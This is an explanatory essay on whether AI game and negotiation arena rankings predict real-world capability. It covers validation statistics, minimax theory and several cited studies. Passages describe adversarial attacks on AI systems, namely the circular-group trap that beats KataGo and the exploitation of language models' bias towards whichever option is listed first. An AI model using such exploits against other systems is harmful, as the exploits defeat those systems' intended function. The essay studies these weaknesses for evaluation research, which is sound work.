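# Whether arena performance predicts real-world strategic, negotiation and persuasion capability

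## What arenas measure and what counts as prediction

An arena is a test that ranks AI agents by their results when they play, bargain or argue against each other under fixed rules. The agents are mostly large language models, programs that produce text and so can name a chess move, make an offer or plead a case. Arenas became popular as ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions, became less useful. A benchmark stops separating models once most of them answer nearly everything correctly, or once the answers have leaked into their training data. Arenas stay useful for longer because the opponents get harder to beat as models improve.

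People who consult these rankings usually want to know how a model will perform outside the arena, such as when it negotiates with a supplier, tries to change a voter's mind or pursues a business strategy for a year. Psychologists use the term "criterion" for the outcome that a test is meant to predict. Whether arena scores predict any real-world criterion is an empirical question that needs careful wording, because "predict" covers several claims that need different evidence.

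### One bargaining match

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, run an arena called Game Arena. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes its ten current games, including Bargaining, in which two players divide a pool of books, hats and basketballs. Each player's values for the items are whole numbers that the other player never sees. The players take turns proposing a split, and either may accept the other's latest offer. If the turns run out before a player accepts, both get zero.

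Suppose the pool holds three books, two hats and a basketball. Player A values each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the basketball at 3. Player B values each book at 2, each hat at 0 and the basketball at 4. The whole pool is worth 10 to each of them. They agree that A takes the hats and the basketball, worth 7 to A, and B takes the books, worth 6 to B, for a total of 13. Giving B the basketball as well would raise the total to 14, but A would then get 4 and B would get 10, so A has good reason to resist the more efficient deal.

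The general terms come from *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from business-school negotiation exercises. A party's BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement) is what it gets if talks fail. Its surplus is what the deal gives it beyond its BATNA, and its share is its surplus divided by the two parties' combined surplus. In Game Arena's Bargaining, both BATNAs are zero, so A's share of the first deal is 7/13, or 54%. If A had an outside offer worth 5, the same deal would give A a surplus of only 2 against B's 6, a share of 25%. A would also reject the 4-to-10 deal, because the outside offer is worth more than the 4 it would get.

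### From matches to a ranking

One match means little, so the arena plays thousands. Plomecka and colleagues report 28,326 bargaining matches among 39 models, with a ceiling of 80 for each pair. The two models swap seats under the same random deal, which stops either from profiting by a lucky draw of values, and the scheduler asks for fewer matches between a pair once their order looks settled. Each match enters the record as a win, a draw or a loss. A Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical method for turning paired contests into a scale, then gives every model a rating $R$ such that

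$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}.$$

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. In the bargaining table, the weakest model is at 0 and the strongest, Gemini 4 Carbon, is at 317. By the rating formula, Gemini 4 Carbon should therefore score about 86% against the weakest model, counting draws as half. In chess, the gap between the strongest and weakest models is 1,648 points, and the weakest would practically never win. Bargaining, as configured here, separates models rather weakly.

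Reducing results to wins and losses also discards how much each player got. A's 7 against 6 counts as much as 10 against 0 would. And if the higher payoff counts as the win and equal payoffs as a draw, a player facing the 4-to-10 split can protect its rating by refusing and taking nothing, even though the person it represents would be better off with the 4. Zhu and colleagues use the shares instead. In their statistical model, a player's expected share depends on the skill gap between the two players, who speaks first, and each player's role in the scenario, so a narrow result moves the ranking less than a lopsided one.

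All of this is cross-play, meaning matches between different models. In self-play, a model faces a copy of itself. The two copies split whatever value there is, so their shares don't measure competitive strength. Self-play can measure how much value the copies create in total, and Zhu and colleagues use it for this under the name "mirror-play". Game Arena excludes self-play from its ratings.

Testing an agent against people changes its counterpart, the party it faces. This matters because a cross-play rating measures performance against a particular pool of opponents, as Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations. Their pool contains no people, so a model could rank first in bargaining by exploiting a habit that the other 38 models share and people lack.

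### The claim under test

Game Arena's promoters have linked performance in games to capability outside them. The launch post, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, presents games as a signal of "general problem-solving intelligence" and describes planning and adapting under pressure in a game as "analogous to the thinking needed to solve complex challenges in science and business". Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, went further in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026), published when the platform added poker and Werewolf, a hidden-role game played entirely through conversation. He wrote that Werewolf tests communication, negotiation and coping with ambiguity, and that agents need the same capabilities to work with people and other agents in companies. He also proposed the game as a safe place to study deception. The technical report, *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi,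 Yan and colleagues, 2026), calls the capabilities that games demand "directly applicable" to real decisions under uncertainty, such as those in financial strategy, supply-chain planning and disaster response.

The launch post's analogy has therefore become a claim that the skills are the same, and then that they apply directly. None of the three texts supports these stronger claims with a measurement outside the games. The technical report's limitations section discusses scheduling, model turnover, a combined rating and the need for more games, but does not mention checking the scores against outcomes elsewhere. Plomecka and colleagues are more cautious. They describe their skill profiles as relative to the models tested and state that the results are not general claims about commercial products.

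If the promoters mean only that games and business draw on overlapping abilities, their claim is plausible but too weak to show which model a business should use. Playing more games doesn't solve this problem. Google promises over a hundred matches for each pair of models, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report 20,000 poker hands per pair. Samples this large make a ranking repeatable, but it can still measure the wrong abilities.

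### Three kinds of prediction

Someone choosing between two models needs rank agreement, which means that the arena puts models in the same order as the criterion does. Someone deciding whether the better model justifies ten times the price needs level agreement, which means that an advantage in the arena is about the same size on the criterion. A regulator or safety team typically wants a threshold claim, which places a model above or below a stated level of real-world capability. An example is "This model takes more than half the surplus from experienced negotiators."

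These can differ. An invented example gives the average share that each of three models obtains in cross-play and then in two studies with people.

| Model | Arena | People, study 1 | People, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 48% | 58% |
| Y | 50% | 46% | 61% |
| Z | 40% | 45% | 59% |

In study 1, the models rank in the same order as in the arena, but the gap between X and Z shrinks from 20 points to 3, and X does not take more than half from people, although its arena result suggested it would. In study 2, X does take more than half from people, but the arena's order of the models no longer holds.

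Researchers have done something like study 1 with real data, though in a neighbouring field. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to replace the participants of social-science experiments with language models. Two large comparisons, covering 156 and 70 experiments, found that simulated effects correlated with human effects at roughly 0.85 in one and 0.5 in the other. In both, the simulations exaggerated the size of the effects. A researcher could use such simulations to guess which of two interventions works better, but would overstate the benefit by quoting its simulated size.

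Arena ratings alone also can't show whether a model has reached a capability threshold, because Bradley–Terry ratings are only relative. Adding 500 points to every model's rating leaves the predicted results unchanged. Tying the scale to an outside standard requires playing the models against opponents of known strength. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues do this for chess by matching models against the engine Stockfish at several skill settings and taking approximate ratings from an established list of engine strengths. They warn that the conversion is less reliable beyond the range of those settings. Negotiation and persuasion have no equivalent of Stockfish, so the opponents of known strength would have to be people.

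### What a validation study needs

A validation study measures the same systems in the arena and on the criterion, the real-world performance the arena is meant to predict, and compares the results. The idea is old in psychology but only recently common in AI evaluation. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) notes that AI researchers often treat a benchmark score as a direct measure of ability, while psychologists first require a test to meet a list of conditions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several of these, including predictive validity (whether the test forecasts later performance) and criterion validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) stresses that scores on tests of one ability should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of unrelated abilities,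 a condition that arenas could easily fail. If a bargaining rating tracks success with human counterparts no better than a trivia quiz does, the rating reflects general model quality.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, show what the full procedure looks like, for benchmarks of commonsense reasoning. They ran the same 23 models, from six model families, on four well-known benchmarks, on revised versions of those benchmarks, and on eight tasks that should require the same everyday knowledge, such as understanding an indirect request. They correlated the rankings. Then they recomputed the correlations after removing what model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests of grammar, mathematics and science could explain. They resampled the models to see how much each estimate depended on which ones happened to be included. Finally they fitted a prediction rule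 on five families and tried it on the sixth, since models from one developer resemble each other and make agreement look better supported than it is. The benchmarks predicted two of the eight tasks well and consistently, and the rest patchily or poorly. (The eight tasks were themselves small multiple-choice tests, so even this study stops short of real-world outcomes.)

In an arena version, researchers would use one fixed release of each model, with the same instructions and tools throughout. They would run the arena, then randomly assign people to negotiate with one of the models. The participants would be the main expense, so researchers may be tempted to save money by testing too few models.

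Spearman's correlation, the usual measure of rank agreement, is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For six models it equals $1 - D/35$, where $D$ is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Six models can be ranked in 720 orders, and only 12 of these have $D$ of 4 or less: the identical order and those that swap either one pair of neighbours or two separate pairs. A two-sided test also counts equally extreme disagreement, so chance alone would produce such a result in 24 of 720 cases, or 3.3% of the time. At $D = 6$, the next possible value, the figure is 5.8%, which is above the conventional 5% threshold. A study of six models therefore needs a correlation of at least $1 - 4/35 = 0.886$ to be statistically significant. Even then the estimate is very imprecise, with a rough 95% interval from about 0.26 to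 0.99. With 23 models, a correlation of about 0.41 would be enough for significance.

Noise makes matters worse. The reliability of a measure is the fraction of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models, with the remainder due to luck. Unreliable measures pull an observed correlation towards zero according to a standard formula,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{arena}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{criterion}}}.$$

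Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, the arena's reliability is 0.8, and the criterion's reliability is 0.5, which is plausible when each model interacts with a few dozen people who differ widely in skill. The expected observed correlation is then $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.51. (This formula is for the ordinary correlation coefficient, but rank correlations shrink in much the same way.) A six-model study needs an observed correlation of 0.886 to reach significance, so it would usually miss this strong relationship. With about sixteen models, an observed correlation of 0.51 would be significant, but roughly half of such studies would still fall below the threshold by chance.

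The choice of models also matters. In Game Arena's bargaining rankings, the models in third to eighth place are within 18 points of each other, which means the third should score about 53% against the eighth. A researcher who picked those six because readers ask about leading models would be trying to predict an order that the arena has barely established, and adding human participants would not fix that. Finding no correlation in a small study of similar models is therefore weak evidence against arenas. A single high correlation is also weak evidence in their favor.

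Many studies with people test a single model, so they can't be used to calculate a correlation, which describes how two measures vary together across models. With two models, both measures will rank them in the same order half the time by chance. Passing the two-sided test takes at least five models, and with five the two orders must match perfectly. Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-5 with business students and obtained a level, meaning how that model did relative to those people in those exercises. A level can support a threshold claim about GPT-5 without any arena results. Extending the claim to the next model up the leaderboard requires a correlation between arena results and performance with people.

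## When strength in one game carries over to new opponents

Game theory suggests where to expect a correlation between arena and real-world performance, even before any validation study. When two players compete over a fixed total, at least one strategy is safe against every opponent, human or machine. This no longer holds when the players can gain or lose together, or when there are more than two, and a strategy that beats one group of players can then do badly with another.

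### What the minimax theorem guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The same is true whenever the two players' payoffs add up to a fixed total. In matching pennies, for example, two players, Row and Column, each pick one of two actions at the same time. If the picks match, Row gets \$20 and Column gets \$10, and if they differ, the payments are reversed. If Row is predictable and Column spots the pattern, Row loses every round. Row therefore needs a mixed strategy, which means picking each action with a set probability.

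Write $u(x, y)$ for Row's average payoff when Row uses the mixed strategy $x$ and Column uses $y$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every such game with finitely many actions,

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v.$$

The left side is the most Row can secure if Column knows $x$ and responds as harmfully as possible. The right side is the least Column can hold Row to if Row knows $y$. Both sides equal $v$, the value of the game. In matching pennies $v$ is \$15, and Row secures it by picking each action half the time, because the picks then match half the time whatever Column does.

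Any Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the same protection. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies $(x^*, y^*)$ in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Column can gain only by reducing Row's payoff. Since Column can't gain by leaving $y^*$, no other strategy leaves Row with less than $v$, so $u(x^*, y) \ge v$ for every $y$. This holds whether or not Column is rational, skilled or a computer, so it covers people too, and their mistakes can't hurt Row. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate this with a small game tree in which a program gets 3 points against a competent opponent and 7 when the opponent blunders.

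The guarantee is only a minimum, though. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random breaks even on average against everyone, including a child who always throws rock. A player who exploits the child's habit will win more against the child but may lose to a cleverer opponent. So even in zero-sum games, which of two players ranks higher can depend on whom they face.

### Exploitability

Few interesting games are small enough for a program to compute an exact equilibrium. How far a strategy falls short is its exploitability, the amount that the worst possible opponent can push its payoff below the value of the game:

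$$\text{exploitability}(x) = v - \min_y u(x,y).$$

If Row picks the first action 70% of the time in matching pennies, Row will match only 30% of the time against a Column who exploits this. Row's average falls to \$13, so the strategy is exploitable for \$2 a round.

An arena measures the average of $u(x,y)$ over the opponents that entered. That average puts no useful limit on how badly an agent could do against its worst possible opponent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that testing against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' particular flaws but are still exploitable themselves.

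Poker programs showed how wide the gap can be. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the three leading programs in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand of each other. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, then built a simple opponent to probe two of those three and two older programs. It kept track of how likely each program was to hold each of the 1,326 possible hands, looked one action ahead, and took more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand from every program it faced. Folding every hand would have cost them 750. The probe also took less from Act1 than from Slumbot, although Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition. (These figures are minimum estimates, so the programs' true exploitability could rank differently.)

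Language models have the same weakness in much simpler games. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six current models several versions of matching pennies, including the one above, and varied which action the prompt listed first. In the zero-sum version with reasoning on, Google's open model Gemma 4, playing as Row, picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in at least 348 of 360. Each action came first in half the prompts, so the totals were close to 50–50 and looked like equilibrium play. These models would average the same \$15 as a perfect player against opponents who ignore the listing order, but an opponent who knew the order would beat them almost every time.

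Foster also offered the models a random-number generator. Haiku and Luna used it in most decisions, and Foster could no longer detect a profit from exploiting them. But access to the generator didn't ensure that a model would play unpredictably. Against the other four, an opponent could still earn about 4 to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff, averaged over all the versions. Some of those versions raised one of Row's prizes and so were no longer zero-sum, but that doesn't change the conclusion.

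### The attacks on Go programs

One objection is that the worst possible opponent may not exist. Lisý and Bowling's probe could look up how each program would bet with every possible hand, which no person at a table can do. Go is a good test of this objection, because its best programs were far stronger than any human and the public had studied them for years.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned mostly by self-play. They trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, letting it query KataGo's network but not inspect the weights. The adversary, trained with about 14% as much compute as KataGo, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that searched enough to be much stronger than the best humans. It won by getting KataGo to build a large circular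 group of stones and then capturing it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, but the adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. A single rating scale like Bradley–Terry can't represent such a cycle, because it assumes that whoever beats a stronger player will also beat a weaker one.

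A Go expert on the team learned to exploit the weakness by studying the adversary's game records. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to win.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from circular positions. This stopped the original adversary. After further training, the adversary was winning 47% of games again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained adversaries, with the defended program examining 65,536 positions per move:

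- Against a May 2024 version of KataGo, after much more training on circular positions, the adversary won 56% of games.
- Against a program that had been through nine rounds of attack and defence, it won 42%.
- Against a program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, it won 78%.

All three lost to variants of the same circular trap, though the defences did make attacks require more compute. An adversary trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the nine-round program won 81% of games when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that it was easy to block any one fixed attack, but that the defended programs still lost to newly developed ones.

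KataGo was therefore as strong as its reputation against ordinary opponents, including professionals, but far weaker against a determined one. Self-play can in theory converge to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training stopped well short of it without anyone noticing. Anyone relying on an arena rank in a zero-sum setting needs to ask how hard opponents will look for weaknesses. They may look hard if the model is widely used because, as Foster notes, what an opponent learns from one copy could work against the others.

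### Shared interests and extra players

The guarantee held because Column could gain only at Row's expense. It no longer holds when both can gain from the same outcome, because if Column departs from the equilibrium, by mistake or out of habit, both players can end up worse off. Carroll and colleagues give a cooperative example alongside their competitive one. The program heads for an outcome worth 8 to each player, but the person takes the other branch and both get 1.

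Such games also tend to have many equilibria. Two people meeting in a corridor pass smoothly if both keep left or if both keep right, and each of these is an equilibrium. An agent that always keeps left gets a perfect score with a copy of itself but bumps into everyone who keeps right.

Bargaining has the same problem. Suppose two parties each claim part of a sum of 100, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more. Every pair of claims that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium, whether 50 and 50 or 70 and 30. An agent that has learned to claim 70 does well against counterparts who have learned to claim 30, but gets nothing from a person who expects an even split. A negotiator can guarantee itself only its best alternative to a deal (its BATNA), by walking away. Counting only wins and losses makes bargaining zero-sum and so restores a safe strategy, but if failed talks count as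 a draw, that strategy can be to refuse every deal.

Adding a third player breaks the guarantee even when the payoffs still sum to zero. In an invented game, three players each point at one of the others. If two point at each other, the third pays each of them \$1 and can do nothing to prevent the loss. Doing well means being chosen as a partner, which depends on what the others expect. Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, has the same difficulty, and self-play has been much better preparation for its two-player version than for the full seven-player game.

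### Self-play agents in a shared kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested the cooperative case with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and serve it. Every soup served earns both cooks the same 20 points. The researchers built five kitchens, including some so cramped that the cooks block each other and one in which neither cook can finish a soup alone.

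Researchers trained some agents by self-play, others within a population of agents, and another with a model of human play built by imitating recorded games between people. They first paired each agent with a separate model of human play that had been kept out of training. The agents that had trained only with other agents scored far lower with this partner than with copies of themselves, and struggled even to match a program that copied human moves.

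Then 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than both of the others. It was clearly ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around an awkward partner, which the simulated human could not do. If so, testing with a simulated partner can exaggerate an agent's failures as well as hide them.

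The self-play agents failed because their conventions clashed with those of their human partners. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents expected everyone to move in a particular direction for each part of the job, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited beside it while their human partner filled the bottom one.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation, that the human model helped merely by exposing the agent to more varied situations. Later work suggests that variety accounts for much of the benefit. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained agents with partners that followed deliberately different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, its method was the only one tested that scored higher with people than an expert human partner did, though only narrowly ($p = 0.045$). *Unifying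 Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners and beat earlier methods both in cross-play and with imitations of human players.

But the variety of training partners has to include what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that trained with a pool of different partners, all trying to make onion soup. When a person wanted to make tomato soup, the agent kept adding onions and ruined it.

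Agents trained by plain self-play still fail in the same way. *PopGen* (2026) paired a self-play agent with four scripted partners who each did only part of the job. With three of them, the team served no soup. One partner filled the pot but never started it, and the agent picked up a dish about 22 times per game but never turned on the heat. An agent trained with a more varied population did at least some of the missing work in each case. Even so, when 40 people played with newer agents in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), the human-AI teams generally scored lower than pairs of AI agents. The paper attributes this to differences in the participants' experience with the game.

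The agents in Carroll and colleagues' study were small networks trained only on one kitchen. Language models learn from human writing and probably start with more human conventions, so their failures may be milder. Still, the kitchen results suggest that in games of shared interests, self-play scores are weak evidence of how well a model will perform with people, and that cross-play helps only to the extent that the other entrants behave like the people the model will meet.

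### How a ranking can reverse

An invented example shows how large this effect can be in a negotiation. Each of two agents proposes how to split 100 with a counterpart, who either accepts or leaves both sides with nothing. Agent A offers 10 and keeps 90, while Agent B offers 40 and keeps 60. In the arena, the counterpart accepts both offers. Human counterparts accept an offer of 10 in 20% of cases and an offer of 40 in 90%.

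| | Average in the arena | Average with people |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 0.2 × 90 = 18 |
| Agent B | 60 | 0.9 × 60 = 54 |

A leads B 90 to 60 in the arena but trails 18 to 54 with people. A's strategy is closer than B's to the textbook equilibrium, because a counterpart who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. In a zero-sum game, being closer to equilibrium would have protected A against new opponents, but in this game A earns only a third as much as B when playing with people.

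The assumption that a counterpart will be pliable is realistic for at least one language model. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated so readily at a low reasoning setting that agents trained only for their own reward learned to exploit it. This finding does not show whether language models in general are more or less pliable than people.

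The arena can rank A and B in the wrong order even if only some of its entrants accept everything. If a fraction $q$ accept everything and the rest respond as people do, A averages $18 + 72q$ and B averages $54 + 6q$, so A ranks higher whenever $q$ is above about 55%.

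## Whether arenas agree with each other and with general benchmarks

Game theory can suggest where arena rankings might fail to carry over to people, but not whether they actually fail. Published scores allow two partial checks that need no human participants. If two arenas rank the same models very differently, they can't both predict the same real-world skill well. If an arena ranks models in the same order as a general benchmark, such as a mathematics or science exam, its ranking predicts nothing that the benchmark's doesn't.

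The limit on disagreement has an exact form. Let $r_{AB}$ be the correlation between arenas A and B, and let $r_{AC}$ and $r_{BC}$ be their correlations with a criterion C. Then

$$r_{AB} \ge r_{AC}\,r_{BC} - \sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}.$$

If two arenas each correlate with real-world capability at 0.9, they must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. At 0.8 the minimum falls to 0.28, so two fairly good predictors may agree only weakly. If two arenas are uncorrelated, they can't both correlate with real-world capability above 0.71. Agreement between arenas doesn't guarantee that either predicts real-world capability, because two arenas can share a fault and still match each other perfectly. Noise lowers observed correlations, so some apparent disagreement is due to chance.

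### Rankings that change within one arena

Even a single arena can produce several rankings. In the benchmark Scoreable Games, six parties, among them an environmental group and a labour union, negotiate over a construction project. After 24 rounds one party makes a final proposal, which succeeds if at least five parties, including the two with vetoes, get their minimum acceptable score. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, reran the benchmark with more models, most of them small or open and all now old. Three of the models played five versions of the game, 20 times each, with these success rates:

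| Version | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55% | 80% | 85% |
| Base, reworded | 55% | 60% | 95% |
| Game 1 | 35% | 25% | 80% |
| Game 2 | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Game 3 | 55% | 0% | 80% |

With 20 runs, gaps of 10 or 20 points mean little. But in Game 3, Mistral-Small succeeded in none of its runs and GPT-4o mini succeeded in 11, a difference too large to be luck. Mistral-Small did better than GPT-4o mini in the base game, so testing only that game would have reversed their ranking.

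Which model ranks higher can also depend on how success is defined. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and Qwen with sixteen versions of the instructions, varying, for example, whether the models had to consider the other parties' preferences before speaking. Qwen had the higher success rate under all sixteen. But when success requires a deal that all six parties can accept, GPT-4o mini was ahead or tied under all sixteen, with 27 such deals in 320 runs to Qwen's 5. A crude program, in which each party adjusts the last proposal until it meets that party's own minimum, found unanimously acceptable deals in 47% of base games, while none of the three models in the table exceeded 5%. These results support Carrasco Pollo and colleagues' description of model comparison on this benchmark as "ambiguous".

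Poker has a more natural measure of success, chips won, but researchers disagree about whether to use it. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) seated seven models at one table for 50 tournaments of 20 hands. It ranked them by chips won and by the average of nine scores for aspects of play, such as bet sizing, bluffing, reading opponents and composure. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips, 15,730, but came fifth on the average. Grok 4 led the average and came second on chips with 3,705. The two rankings correlate at 0.57, which could easily be chance with seven models ($p = 0.18$).

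Singla and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard misranks the models. Their data don't establish this, because the players compete for chips and no outside evidence shows that the nine-part average is a better guide to skill. First and fifth place on that average differ by only 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok's lead in bluffing is based on six bluffs, although the scoring rules class samples below twenty as low-confidence. The bet-sizing score rewards closeness to theoretically optimal play, but beating weak opponents often means departing from it. The chip totals also don't settle the order of the five models between Claude and last-placed Kimi K2, because only Claude's gain and Kimi K2's loss are statistically distinguishable from zero.

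Labelling a score "bluffing" or "persuasion" also doesn't show that it measures a separate ability. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tags each of its more than 57 text games with up to five skills. A model's persuasion score is a weighted average of its ratings in the games tagged for persuasion, so a model that plays every game well will score highly even if it has no particular talent for persuasion.

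Other poker contests had different winners. GPT-5.2 ranked first among 17 models in Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, which ran 20,000 hands. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that o3 won a five-day tournament of nine models. Neither winner played in Poker Arena, so these results don't contradict or confirm its ranking.

### Gemini's lead on Game Arena

Results on Google's Game Arena looked more consistent in early 2026. Kelly listed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash as the top two models in chess, and The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that they also led in poker and Werewolf. (Google had not yet released its full poker leaderboard when Kelly wrote.) Chess players can see the whole board, poker players can't see each other's cards, and Werewolf depends on conversation. The same models leading in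 all three is consistent with a common ability that helps in each game.

Other explanations fit equally well. Two models from one developer provide little more evidence than one. Both were also new and generally strong, and new models with better reasoning tend to top many lists at once, including ones unrelated to games. The chess leader had already changed as new models were released. Chessdom reported that o3 won Game Arena's first chess ranking, in 2025, with an estimated human rating of 1686 against 1395 for Grok in second place. The top two places also don't show whether the three games rank the remaining models in the same order.

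Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives both that model and Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 156 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a general measure of model capability. On chess puzzles, Gemini solved 51% and Claude 21%. At Singla and colleagues' poker table, Claude finished far ahead and Gemini lost 2,095 chips. Each model did much better than the other at one of the games, despite their equal general scores. This is evidence against a single ability behind all games, though one pair of models can't settle the question.

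### Negotiation results beside general benchmarks

*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) compared negotiation results with general benchmarks for six models, all from 2024 or earlier: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. The models haggled over one item in 1,737 rounds. The item cost the seller 40 to make, the buyer would pay at most 60, and neither knew the other's figure. The seller won if the price was above 50, and the buyer won if it was below 50.

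Jeon and colleagues report that models with higher benchmark scores generally negotiated better, but they give no correlation coefficient and their table of benchmark scores has gaps. Its figures are enough for a rough calculation over five models at a time:

| Rank correlation with | Win rate as seller | Win rate as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.67 | 0.15 |

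All four are positive. None is statistically significant, since with five models only a perfect match would be.

GPT-4 Turbo is the clearest exception. It scored 85.4 on MMLU, close to Gemini 1.5 Pro's 85.9, but won only 8% of its rounds as seller, against Gemini's 60%. It won 48% as buyer, so its weakness was specific to selling. Instructions also mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Jeon and colleagues gave each player a personality, and competitive sellers won 65% of rounds while altruistic ones won 15%.

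These results suggest that general ability helps in simulated bargaining, at least among models that differ widely in quality. They don't show whether the bargaining scores contain any information beyond general ability.

### A test with general capability held fixed

Answering this requires many games, a wide range of models and a general measure to compare against. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) provide all three in *GENSTRAT*. They argue that models master or memorize fixed sets of games, as they do other benchmarks, and that a fixed set can't show how performance changes when the rules change. So their program generates new two-player zero-sum card games with betting and hidden information. In one of them, players hold three cards from a deck of eight, may pay to peek at an opponent's card, and lose points for holding kings.

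Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 varied games from 2,000 usable ones and ran 40,412 matches among twelve models. GPT-6 Astra came first, winning 0.72 chips per game more than the average model, and Llama 3.3 70B came last, at 2.56 below the average. The ranking was fairly stable across games, as rankings from random sets of 12 games had a median correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking. But ranking the models by wins instead of chips in the same matches produced an order that correlated with the original at only 0.77. Two arenas with different scoring rules could therefore disagree by that much even if the models played identically in both.

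Shadarevian and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for patterns that many scores share, to test whether models have distinct specialities. After removing each model's average, they found one pattern, which accounted for 38% of the standardized variation. In this pattern, some games widen the gap between strong and weak models, chiefly those where the best move depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds. They found no statistically detectable second pattern, which might have separated bluffers from planners, though the test could have missed a weak one. These results give little support to profiles with nine or ten separate skills.

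The ranking also carried over to unfamiliar games. Predictions made before play correlated at 0.96 with results on ten new betting games. Six purpose-built games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation over a four-issue contract, were then tested on ten models. Results on each game correlated with the original ranking at between 0.66 and 0.88, and results on all six combined correlated at 0.95. In the negotiation, the ranking predicted what a model earned for itself (0.82) better than the value the two parties created together (0.54).

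All of this could still reflect general quality. To test that, Shadarevian and colleagues used the text leaderboard of LMArena, where people vote on which of two models' answers they prefer. A partial correlation estimates how closely two measures would agree among models with the same score on a third:

$$r_{SN \cdot L} = \frac{r_{SN} - r_{SL}\,r_{NL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SL}^2)(1-r_{NL}^2)}}.$$

Here $S$ is strength on the 50 games, $N$ is strength on the six new ones and $L$ is the LMArena score. The original and new games correlate at 0.95, and LMArena correlates with each at 0.72. The partial correlation between $S$ and $N$, controlling for $L$, is therefore $(0.95 - 0.72^2)/(1 - 0.72^2)$, or about 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 1.00. It would be near zero if the games shared only general quality as LMArena measures it. Before looking up any LMArena score, the researchers had specified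 an analysis using three of the new games, which gave 0.98.

The result is evidence of a game-playing ability that LMArena doesn't measure, but it depends partly on two of the ten models. GPT-6 Astra ranks first in both sets of games and fifth on LMArena, while Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first on LMArena and fifth in both sets of games. Without these two models, the partial correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.69.

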